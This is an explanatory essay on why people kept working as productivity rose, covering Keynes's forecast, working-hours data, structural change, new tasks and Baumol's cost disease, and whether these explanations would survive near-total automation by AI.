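# What Kept People Employed as Machines Improved, and Whether It Survives Near-Total Automation

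## Keynes's forecast and what happened to working hours

Machines have taken over much of the work that people once did by hand, but most adults still work for pay. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an hour of work now produces about 24 times as much worldwide as it did in 1800. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026), which uses surveys from 160 countries, finds that 59 per cent of the world's adults have a job and that they work an average of 43 hours a week.

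Economists have argued for about two centuries about why this is so. Until now they could assume that people did some things better than machines, but artificial intelligence may remove that condition. In the limiting case, near-total automation, machines can do all or almost all the tasks that people now do for pay, whether or not it is profitable to use them for every task. Explanations of past employment may or may not hold in that case, and to find out we first need to know the facts they have to explain.

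### What Keynes predicted

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published at the start of the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that the slump obscured a long rise in living standards. He wrote that they had barely changed in the four thousand years before 1700, but that technology and compound interest had since raised them about fourfold in Europe and the United States. By his figures, capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he expected mankind by then to have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, or to be within sight of solving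 it.

Keynes based the fifteen-hour week on people's ingrained need for some work, which he called "the old Adam", rather than on an estimate of how much labour society would need. He thought people would share out whatever work was left in three-hour shifts to satisfy that need. He did expect farming, mining and manufacturing to need only a quarter of the accustomed effort, possibly within his own lifetime. He used the term technological unemployment for the period when machines saved labour faster than people found new uses for it, and he considered it temporary. His forecast rested on a distinction between absolute needs, which people can satisfy, and the need to feel superior to others, which may have no limit.

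Keynes's forecast was right about income but not about hours. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, calculated that before the financial crisis of 2007–9 American output per head was on course to exceed nine times its 1929 level by 2029, and that even after the crisis it was on course for eight times. Full-time American workers put in 69 hours a week in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. The decline then stopped, and the 2012 figure of 38.5 hours was the same as in 1980. Keynes expected the working week to shorten by 32 hours in a century, but it shortened by about eight in the first eighty years or so.

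### How far hours fell

Keynes's forecast followed a real decline in working hours. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) finds that hours per person fell by a little under half a per cent a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, a rate that halves them in about 150 years. A 47-hour week shrinking at that rate from 1930 would be about thirty hours in 2030. To reach fifteen, it would have had to shrink more than twice as fast. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right about the direction of the change but badly wrong about its size.

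They also regard the flat American record since the war as an exception. In most rich countries hours per person kept falling, and even in the United States, on their figures, hours per employed worker fell by about 0.2 per cent a year after 1970. American hours per person held up because a larger share of the population took jobs. Friedman, who adjusts for the business cycle, reads the same decades as flat. Over the longer span, Andreescu and colleagues estimate that the average worker's year shrank from about 3,200 hours in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025, with most of the fall between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and labour parties grew strong. They estimate that people took 35 to 40 per cent of productivity growth as leisure, since output per head rose 15-fold but would have risen 24-fold had hours not changed. The effect looks smaller when stated as a rate, with hours falling by about 0.15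 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in productivity.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that people work less as incomes rise, though this evidence is weaker. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2017) uses closely comparable surveys from 49 countries. It finds that adults, including those without a job, work an average of 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of the world's countries and 19.0 in the richest third. That gap is twice the fall in American hours per adult during the twentieth century. *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), an NBER summary of research by Gethin and Saez covering far more countries, reports a flatter pattern, with 23 hours in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. The two studies differ mainly on poor countries, and part of the difference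 may come from their choice of surveys. Bick and colleagues kept only countries whose surveys ran through the whole year, because farm work is seasonal, while Gethin and Saez used almost every labour force survey they could find.

Much of the fall came among the young and the old, as teenagers went to school and old people retired on pensions. Once Gethin and Saez allow for school attendance and pension coverage, a country's income no longer predicts how much its young and old people work. They find hardly any change among people aged 20 to 59. Americans in this age group, again counting those without a job, averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average about the same today. Men's hours fell while women's paid hours rose. Gethin and Saez conclude that schooling, pensions and rules on working time determine hours, rather than growth itself.

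Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, use a model of how households choose their hours and reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that people in rich countries work less mainly because they can afford to. The two accounts are probably closer than they sound, because a country has to grow fairly rich before it can keep its sixteen-year-olds in school and support its old people. Higher income may therefore reduce hours through the institutions that Gethin and Saez credit.

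The flat record of working hours among people of prime working age has fed a common claim that a century of rising productivity brought no extra leisure. One source of the claim is an early draft by the economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis, which NBER's *Where Did All the Leisure Go?* (2007) summarised as finding that leisure per head was the same as 105 years before. The final version, *A Century of Work and Leisure*, reports a gain of four or five hours a week, after counting most of the time that young people no longer spend at work as schooling.

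Other estimates for the recent decades are higher. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, used surveys in which people record how they spend their day, and found that between 1965 and 2003 American men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week and women four to eight. Men gained it by doing less paid work and women by doing less housework, which counts of paid hours leave out. The working-paper version likens the gain to five to ten extra weeks of holiday a year. Ramey (2007), in *How Much Has Leisure Really Increased*, objected that Aguiar and Hurst had classed activities inconsistently between surveys and had counted as leisure some things that people do not much enjoy. Her corrected figures are one to four hours for men and three to five for women. Even the lowest of these figures is a gain in leisure, though a small one compared with an eightfold rise in output.

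### Why a higher wage pulls both ways

Economic theory does not require people to work less as they get richer. Suppose a worker earns £10 an hour for 40 hours a week, and her pay doubles to £20 while prices stay the same. Her real wage, meaning what an hour's pay buys, also doubles. An hour off now costs her £20 worth of goods instead of £10, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she could also buy everything she bought before with only 20 hours of work, and richer people tend to want more of most things, including free time. This is the income effect, and it is a reason to work less. If the two effects cancel out, she still works 40 hours and spends twice as much. If the income effect is slightly stronger, she might work 36 hours and earn £720, taking most of the gain as goods and a little as free time. The estimate by Andreescu and colleagues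 implies a 36-hour week for a doubling of productivity.

Boppart and Krusell worked out what preferences people must have for hours to fall at a steady rate while the economy grows at a steady rate. A person's wellbeing in a given year has to depend on c·v(h·c^(ν/(1−ν))), where c is consumption, h is hours worked, v is a function that falls as its argument rises, and ν is a number below one. When ν is above zero, the same hours are more of a burden to someone who consumes more. If productivity grows by a factor γ each year, hours are multiplied by γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν). Setting ν to zero gives constant hours, which is what most macroeconomic models assume. With ν at 0.2 and productivity growing by 2 per cent a year, hours fall by about 0.4 per cent a year and consumption rises by about 1.6 per cent, which is roughly the historical pattern. Keynes was right that people would take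 some of their gains as time, but he overestimated how much. For consumption to rise eightfold while the American week goes from 47 hours to 15, ν has to be about 0.35.

### Why hours did not fall further

Friedman argues that most people never received the income Keynes forecast. Output per head is an average, and the median American family gained far less. Its income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only 0.3 per cent a year afterwards. At the average rate for the whole period, its income would multiply just over three and a half times in a century, which is below the bottom of Keynes's range. The hourly wage of non-supervisory private-sector workers, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973 and had slipped to $20.13 by 2013. The working week stopped shrinking at about the time ordinary pay stopped growing, and Friedman relies heavily on this coincidence.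 He uses it to reject the idea that social convention keeps people at work, since convention had allowed the week to fall from nearly 70 hours to under 40 and was unlikely to have suddenly become more rigid in the 1970s.

The timing is good evidence that slow pay growth kept people working long hours, but this explanation fits badly with who works long hours now. If it were right, people whose pay rose fast should have cut their hours. Bick and colleagues find that in the United States hours rise with a person's wage, although in most countries they fall with it. In Government Executive's *Why Americans Work So Much Despite Economist John Maynard Keynes' Prediction*, Friedman responds to this point by saying that many top earners like their work and draw meaning from it. The quality of work must then be part of the explanation. Other countries also pose a problem, because by Friedman's own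 account inequality widened in practically all the rich countries, yet in most of them hours per person kept falling.

Work has become less unpleasant. In 1870 a quarter of American workers were farmers and another fifth were hired farm hands; together the two groups now make up about 1 per cent. *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work*, a working paper, presents a model in which work that keeps getting more pleasant holds hours constant even though the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. Friedman again objects that the dates don't fit, because the move from fields to offices was well under way before the 1970s.

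The economist Tyler Cowen (2017) argues in *Why Hasn't Economic Progress Lowered Work Hours More?* that how much progress there has been depends on which of these answers is right. If people work long hours to get ahead of one another and their efforts cancel out, much of the measured rise in living standards is illusory. If they work because they like it more than economists suppose, the rise is real and the statistics may even understate it. Cowen also cautions that nobody knows well how much of the working day people spend working. He cites one estimate, based on workers' own reports, that they are idle for 7 per cent of the day, and he suspects that the true figure is higher.

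### Why people wanted work, and why anyone hired them

All of these answers are about labour supply, or how much people want to work for pay. They explain why workers who could have chosen a shorter week did not, but not why employers still wanted to hire them, which is a matter of labour demand. The literature on Keynes often conflates supply and demand, and so did Keynes. His fifteen-hour week needed both people who were content to work fifteen hours and employers who would pay enough for those hours.

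In a 1965 passage that Friedman cites, the economist James Meade argued that if highly automated industries needed only a small part of the workforce, competition for the remaining jobs would push wages down and the owners of the machines would take a growing share of income. Everyone else would end up as "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on". People in Meade's scenario are as eager to work as ever, but that doesn't keep their pay from falling.

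Economists offer four main explanations for the survival of work, and they answer different halves of the problem:

- People's wants grow with their income, and someone has to make the new things they want. This bears on both supply and demand. It depends on people not reaching satiation, the point at which more of the same good adds almost nothing to their wellbeing, and on the new things needing human work.
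- People compete for status, and work to afford status goods, things they want because others have less of them or cannot have them. This explains mainly why they wanted to work.
- Work that machines cannot do becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. This explains why employers kept hiring. It includes the cost disease described by the economist William Baumol, in which services whose productivity barely grows become dearer relative to goods whose productivity grows fast. It also includes the weak link, or bottleneck, a task that holds back total output because nothing else can stand in for it.
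- People like some services to come from other people. This too explains hiring. It concerns human-intrinsic goods, which buyers value partly because a person made or provided them, and it matters most if spending on them has an income elasticity above one, so that they take a growing share of the budget as incomes rise.

The debate about AI has raised another argument on the demand side, based on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even one who is better at every task. Opportunity cost is what someone gives up by not putting a resource to its best alternative use. The resource here is usually compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems, which is limited at any moment but grows over time.

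In all these arguments, a task is a single piece of work and a job is a set of tasks, so machines can take over some of a job's tasks while a person does the rest.

### Work, wages and the labour share

Whether people have work, whether their wages are enough to live on, and how much of all income goes to labour are separate questions. The part of income that pays for work is called the labour share, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, land and firms. Between 1973 and 2013 most Americans of working age had jobs, but the typical hourly wage fell. Wages can also rise while the labour share falls. If labour receives 60 per cent of income, and output then rises tenfold while everyone keeps a job and wages double, workers are twice as well off but their share drops to 12 per cent.

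Labour's share of income has historically been about 60 per cent. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, said it was surprising that the share had stayed so high through all the automation since the Industrial Revolution. He also said that the employment rate of Americans of prime working age was close to its record, set in 2000. Whether the labour share has fallen in recent decades is disputed. In 2015 Friedman treated it as established that the share had been shrinking for about two decades in most advanced economies. Imas responded to such claims by saying that statisticians had changed their accounting rules over the same years, and he cited work by an economist named Atkinson in which the fall disappears when the rules are held constant.

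Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch who took part in the same interview, suggested that the labour share has held steady because no product has yet been automated all the way down its supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, he said, owners of capital receive only about half of the value once one counts the work that went into the machines and parts. If he is right, the steady labour share of the past is weak evidence about a future in which some supply chains need no people.

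### How close AI is to the premise

The best available measure of how close AI is to near-total automation comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the horizon of the best models at about an hour and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. Those models almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, and rarely at tasks that take more than about four hours. Newer models can complete much longer tasks. However, METR tested largely software tasks with results that a computer could check. Near-total automation would also have to cover nursing, roofing and other paid physical work, which METR's figures don't measure.

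## The view that growing wants always create new work

When a machine makes something cheaper, its customers have money left over. They spend it on other things, which somebody has to make. On this view, work cannot run out as long as people keep finding new things to want. This is the oldest answer to the fear that machines will eliminate jobs, and two centuries of experience seem to support it.

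### Ricardo and the lump of labour

The English economist David Ricardo at first thought machinery was good for everyone, because workers who lost one job would find another. In 1821 he changed his mind and added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, warning that labourers could suffer because "some of their number will be thrown out of employment". *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) quotes this passage as an early example of a fear that has not come true. Imas made a similar point in his interview with Patel. He said that machines did take over the jobs of Ricardo's day, but that Ricardo would be astonished by how many people have jobs in 2026.

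Imas attributes the mistake to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. The charge is a little unfair to Ricardo, who knew that displaced workers could move. He worried that if employers bought machines with money they would otherwise have spent on wages, and total output fell as a result, there would be less with which to employ people. Tabarrok's quotation omits this condition. AI again raises Ricardo's question of whether money once spent on wages will continue to be spent on them.

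### How a cheaper good leads to a new job

Suppose a hundred people each earn £100 a week and spend £40 of it on food and £60 on everything else. Forty of them grow the food and sixty make the rest. Then a cheap new machine lets each farm worker grow four times as much, and competition between farms cuts the price of food to a quarter. Everyone can now buy the same food for £10 and has £30 left over. If they spend £2 of that on extra food and £28 on other things, twelve workers grow all the food and eighty-eight make the rest. Twenty-eight people have had to change jobs, but nobody is out of work. Everyone eats a fifth more and has nearly half as much again of everything else.

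About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, as Imas points out in *What will be scarce?*. Farms produced far more food and charged less for it, but people can eat only so much, so food took a shrinking share of their budgets. Workers left for factories and later for shops, offices, schools and hospitals. Economists call this movement structural change, and it can leave the sector whose productivity rises most as a smaller part of the economy.

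Tabarrok describes two other ways automation can help workers. First, it makes machines more profitable to own, so firms build more of them, and each remaining worker has more equipment and produces more. Second, new machines also replace older ones. He argues that when farmers switched from horse-drawn ploughs to tractors, they made food cheaper without displacing labour.

### Cotton, steel and cars

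Automation can even add jobs in the industry it transforms. During the nineteenth century, American output of cotton cloth per hour of work rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much, so the mills hired more workers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

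In his model an industry's output is A·L, where L is the number of workers and A is what each of them produces. Competition keeps the price at the wage divided by A. If D is the quantity that buyers want at that price, employment is L = D/A. When A rises by 1 per cent, the price falls by 1 per cent, sales rise by the elasticity, and the industry needs 1 per cent less labour for each unit. Employment therefore changes by the elasticity minus one. It grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, put the elasticity far above one when each industry was young and close to zero at the end:

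| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen explains the decline in employment by supposing that people have many uses for a good and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy only enough for their first set of clothes. As the price falls, they can afford more clothes and then curtains, and sales rise sharply. Once they have cloth for nearly every purpose, further price cuts hardly increase sales. American mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Employment at steelworks fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition contributed, especially from the 1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

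His formula also implies that employment in every industry must eventually shrink, because each person's demand for a product such as cloth has a ceiling, while output per worker can keep rising. Total employment can hold up only if young industries, where demand is still elastic, keep replacing the old ones.

### Richer buyers or cheaper goods

Spending can move between sectors for two reasons. Buyers respond to changes in relative prices (the price effect), and they spend their money in different proportions as they get richer (the income effect). Here the income effect refers to changes in what people buy, not in how much they work, as it did in the discussion of working hours. The view that wants keep growing relies mainly on the income effect.

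To separate the two, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, used data on 39 countries since the Second World War, ranging from Ghana to the United States, with an average of 42 years for each. They compared employment in agriculture (a) and services (s) with employment in manufacturing (m), using the equation

log(Lᵢ/Lₘ) = (1−σ)·log(pᵢ/pₘ) + (1−σ)(εᵢ−1)·log C + a constant for each country and sector,

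where L is employment, p is price, C is real consumption per head and i stands for agriculture or services. The first term is the price effect and the second is the income effect. The parameter σ measures how readily buyers switch between sectors when prices change, and εᵢ measures how strongly demand for a sector grows with income, with manufacturing set at one. They estimated σ at 0.57, which means that buyers do not switch much.

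Comin and colleagues found that, for the average country and year, a 1 per cent rise in total spending increased spending on agricultural goods by 0.56 per cent, on manufactures by 1.03 per cent and on services by 1.14 per cent. Surveys of American and Indian households showed similar patterns in which sectors gain as people get richer, despite the income gap between the two countries. Price effects accounted for only 2 per cent of the predicted movement between agriculture and manufacturing within countries, and 27 per cent of the movement between manufacturing and services. They conclude that income effects explain over 73 per cent of structural change, though Imas gives the figure as over 75 per cent.

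That percentage applies to the movement the model predicts, and the model captures only 57 per cent of the variation in services relative to manufacturing. The percentage also depends on the form of the equation. The economist Timo Boppart assumed a different form and found that income and prices mattered about equally in the United States. Bessen doubts that income drove the rise and fall of individual industries. American income per head rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while the real price of cotton cloth fell about a thousandfold. The two results are compatible, because a price collapse can drive the rise and fall of the cotton industry while rising income determines how much people spend on manufactures as a whole. Either way, productivity growth started the process, because it makes people richer.

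### New tasks for people

None of this explains why new spending should create work for people rather than pay for more machines. The most influential answer is a 2018 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In it, production is a list of tasks ordered by how good people are at them relative to machines. Machines do the tasks at the bottom and people do the rest. Automation moves the boundary up, which displaces workers. Inventors also add new tasks at the top, where people have the advantage, and these replace old tasks at the bottom.

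As a simplified example, suppose there are a hundred tasks, each taking the same share of spending, and people do sixty of them. The labour share is 60 per cent. If machines take over ten more tasks, it falls to 50 per cent. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten old machine tasks, it returns to 60 per cent. Total wages can rise even without the new tasks, because automation makes the economy more productive, but output must grow by more than 20 per cent to outweigh the drop in the labour share from 60 to 50 per cent.

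Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the balance between automation and new work tends to correct itself. When automation makes labour cheaper, firms have less reason to automate further and more reason to create new tasks for people. But in their model, if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate every task.

Economists had little direct evidence on new tasks until Autor, Chin and colleagues counted them in *New Frontiers* (2024). The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words, and its clerks sort the answers using an index of about 35,000 job titles. When clerks keep seeing a title that fits no entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. The additions include airplane designer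 in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970, fingernail technician in 2000 and sommelier in 2010.

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. The bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held them. Many new titles also describe old work that had become more specialised or more common. For example, restaurants employed wine waiters long before the bureau added the title "sommelier" in 2010. The estimate therefore does not prove the common claim that six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940.

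To test where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues also compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, such as a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, such as a 1999 patent for a way to repair fingernails. Occupations with many augmentation patents gained new job titles and more workers. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected. Autor and colleagues also found, tentatively, that automation's negative effect on employment has grown since 1980, while augmentation's positive effect has not.

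These results support the claim that demand creates new kinds of work. Occupations gained new titles more slowly when they lost sales to Chinese imports, and faster when an ageing or growing population raised demand for their work. But Tabarrok also argues that automation itself creates tasks, because someone has to build, supervise and maintain the machines. The patent evidence gives that claim little support, at least within the occupations that machines enter.

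### What happened to the telephone operators

National totals cannot show what became of the people whose jobs disappeared. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) traced what happened to telephone operators. In 1920, operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T installed mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves, in more than half of the national telephone network. It converted cities at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare 261 smaller cities that changed over by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not.

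The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city changed over. This removed about 2 per cent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which the company recruited. But the next cohorts of young women were no less likely to have jobs. They became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell much.

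The women who already worked as operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to have a job than similar women in cities that had kept their operators. Among those of all ages who still worked, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change. In the interview with Patel, Imas said the operators found new work at lower pay, which is true of this group but less so of the women who came after them.

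The case supports Acemoglu and Restrepo more than the simple spending story. Mechanical switching did little for productivity, so it cannot have freed much income to spend on other things. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as employers finding uses for workers who had become available. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing towns and during the Depression. It also depended on offices having plenty of typing and filing that no machine could yet do.

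### Employment in 2026

The latest American figures do not show a collapse in work. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the year the labour force shrank by a million. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent and prices by 3.7 per cent, so the real wage fell slightly even though unemployment was low. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted in the article, called the report "awesomely strong" and said that employers were short of people to hire.

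Figures like these are weak evidence about near-total automation. People still do most paid tasks, so even someone who expects wages to collapse once machines can do everything would expect high employment today. For now, building AI takes a lot of human work. Factories added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by investment in AI. A shrinking labour force could reflect ageing, lower immigration or workers who have given up looking, and the monthly totals don't separate these causes.

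### Where the argument needs people

Growing wants create demand for goods and services. This has always meant demand for labour too, because every good needed people somewhere in its supply chain, even computers, as Trammell's estimate of their capital share showed. A family that spent less on food and more on computers was therefore still paying for people's work, so what it wanted next hardly mattered for employment.

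Growing wants may not create new work for people if machines run some supply chains from start to finish. In the example of the hundred workers, suppose that each person spends the £28 saved on food on something that machines make without any human work. That spending creates no jobs for the twenty-eight farm workers who lost theirs. The money goes to the owners of the machines, and the twenty-eight get work only if those owners spend it on something that people make. The lump-of-labour fallacy is still a fallacy, because the amount of work to do keeps growing, but machines can do the additional work.

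Bessen accepts this limit. He assumes in his formula that an industry cannot produce anything without workers, and he writes that demand stops affecting employment if machines replace people completely. He therefore applies his argument only to the next ten or twenty years. He also shows that complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, lift operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Technology made some others obsolete, such as telegraph operator, but in most occupations machines took over only some of the tasks.

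The argument from new tasks depends on a similar condition. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks restore the labour share because people are relatively better at them. In the past, people had this advantage because engineers could not design a machine for a task until the task existed. AT&T's predecessor opened its first telephone exchange in 1878, and the company relied on people to connect most calls for about forty years while mechanical switching developed. An AI system that can learn a new job from instructions, as a new employee does, could start without that delay, either alongside the first human recruits or instead of them.

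Suppose that, in the list of a hundred tasks, machines take over ten of people's tasks each round and ten new tasks replace ten old machine tasks. If people get all the new tasks, the labour share stays at 60 per cent. If they get five, it falls by five points a round and reaches zero after twelve rounds. If machines get them all, it reaches zero after six. Even in that last case, workers need not become poorer at once, because output may grow quickly. To keep total wages constant, output must rise by 20 per cent in round one, by a third in round three and by 100 per cent in round five. No amount of growth is enough in round six, because the labour share is then zero.

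The Census Bureau's index could not show such a change directly, because it lists only jobs that people hold. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they had no way to measure them. Their 60 per cent is the share of today's human work that is new, so it cannot be used to work out what fraction of all new tasks went to people, now or in 1950.

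Tabarrok replies that new tasks will keep going to people because machines will be busy. As AI takes on more valuable work, using it for anything else becomes more costly, while idle workers become cheaper to hire, so inventors earn more from technology that puts people to work. If he is right, people could keep jobs that machines can also do. But his defence depends on a shortage of machines, not on growing wants, and it fails if firms can add machines as fast as people think of new uses for them.

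Trammell gives a different reason that work may survive, one that does involve wants. If people soon have enough of everything that machines make alone, those goods may become so cheap that they take up very little of anyone's budget, however many there are. Spending would then go to whatever still involves people. The growth of services in Comin and colleagues' data cannot show whether this would happen, because their household surveys count rent, utilities and television subscriptions as services, along with health care and restaurant meals, and some of these need far less human work than others.

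## The view that work machines cannot do becomes more valuable

The money that machines save customers creates work only if some of it goes to people. One reason to expect that it will is that machines improve some kinds of work much faster than others, so the people who do the rest can charge more. This argument depends mainly on relative prices, whereas the argument from growing wants depends on buyers getting richer.

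### The string quartet

Four musicians need as many hours to play a string quartet today as they did in 1800, while an average hour of work produces about 24 times as much as it did then. Musicians would leave for other jobs if concert halls didn't pay them close to what they could earn elsewhere, so concert tickets become more expensive relative to shirts.

Baumol and Bowen (1966) used this reasoning in *Performing Arts* to explain the rising costs of theatres and orchestras. American output per hour had grown by about 2 per cent a year for half a century. A car maker could offset some or all of a pay rise by making more cars per hour. An orchestra could do little of this, because in live performance "the end product is the labor of the performer". If wages rise at 2 per cent a year, they double in about 35 years, and so does the labour cost of a concert.

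Baumol applied the idea to the whole economy in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), contrasting activities whose productivity rises steadily with those, such as teaching, where it barely changes. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and he remarked that critics and audiences would not welcome attempts to make it more efficient. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) explains that employers in both kinds of activity compete for the same workers, so wages everywhere follow productivity in the fast-improving activities. Baumol cautioned that the difference was one of degree, since even a professor had become more productive now that she could travel by jet.

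"Cost disease" is a misleading name, because the rising relative price of concerts doesn't force people to give them up. An hour's average pay still buys about as much live music as it did in 1800, and far more of most other things.

### A hundred workers, goods and care

Suppose a hundred workers can each make one unit of goods or provide one unit of care a day, and that people want the two in equal amounts. Fifty workers make goods, fifty provide care, and a unit of care trades for one unit of goods. Then new machines let each goods worker make ten units. If no one changed jobs, there would be 500 units of goods and only 50 of care, so workers move into care until the amounts match again, with about nine workers making 91 units of goods and the other 91 providing 91 units of care.

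A goods worker now earns ten units of goods a day. Nobody will provide care for less, so a unit of care costs ten units of goods, and care takes 91 per cent of all spending instead of 50. Carers are no better at their work than before, but their pay in goods has risen tenfold. Their standard of living has risen by only 82 per cent, because a pair, meaning one unit of goods and one of care, costs eleven units of goods, and a day's pay buys 0.91 of a pair instead of half. Progress in goods alone can at most double what these people consume, because even if goods took no labour to make, all hundred workers would provide care and each could have only one pair a day.

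All this depends on how willing buyers are to replace care with goods. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities people buy changes when the ratio of the prices changes by 1 per cent. If σ is constant, and people divide their spending evenly when the prices are equal, then

spending on care ÷ spending on goods = (price of care ÷ price of goods)^(1−σ).

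In the example people always want equal amounts, so σ is zero. With care ten times as expensive as goods, other values give different results:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Care's share of spending | Workers in care |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 76 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 9% | 9 |

When σ is two, people buy much less care when it is expensive, and 91 people make goods. People spend more on work that machines have not improved only if σ is below one, meaning that this work is a poor substitute for what machines produce.

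All hundred people have jobs in every row, because goods still need workers. If machines made the goods without workers and only people could provide care, σ would instead determine labour's share of income. With σ below one, carers' share would rise towards 100% as goods became plentiful. With σ above one, it would fall towards zero, although their pay measured in goods would keep rising.

### The record of American industries

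Nordhaus tested Baumol's argument on data for American industries from 1948 to 2001 in a 2006 working paper, *Baumol's Diseases*, and a 2008 journal article. Industries whose productivity grew slowly saw their prices rise and their output fall relative to other industries. Their share of the economy still grew, which held back overall productivity growth. An elasticity below one produces this combination of a rising share and a falling relative quantity. Outside manufacturing, the industries that improved fastest also tended to add hours and jobs more slowly.

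Most economists accept that productivity and prices are inversely linked. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* polled a panel of economists, and Pete Klenow of Stanford said the link "jumps out at you when looking at the data". The panel disagreed about which industries have the cost disease. David Cutler of Harvard said the argument held for sectors without technological change, but that health care had a lot of such change. Some economists also see more room for efficiency in hospitals and schools than most people recognise.

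The cost disease is probably not the main reason so many people now work in services. Comin and colleagues traced that shift mainly to rising incomes rather than to prices. However, Nordhaus's results support a narrower claim that matters for wages, which is that people whose work improves slowly can share in the progress made elsewhere.

### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to the tasks that go into a single product. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993, partly inspired by O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what we are good at.

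The most detailed version comes from two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They write output as

Y = Z·(∫ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)), with Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ.

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its importance and Z covers other sources of productivity. K is machines, L is labour, and a and b are how much of the task a machine or a worker can do. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever costs less per unit. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is well below one. The March 2026 draft sets it at 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace labour across whole economies mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti regard those as upper limits for single tasks.

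Suppose there are two tasks and σ is 0.5, which reduces the formula to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 100 units, total output is 50. If one task then produces 1,000, total output rises to 91, and as that task's production grows without limit, total output approaches 100. Total output cannot exceed the output of the other task, the weak link, however good machines get at the first.

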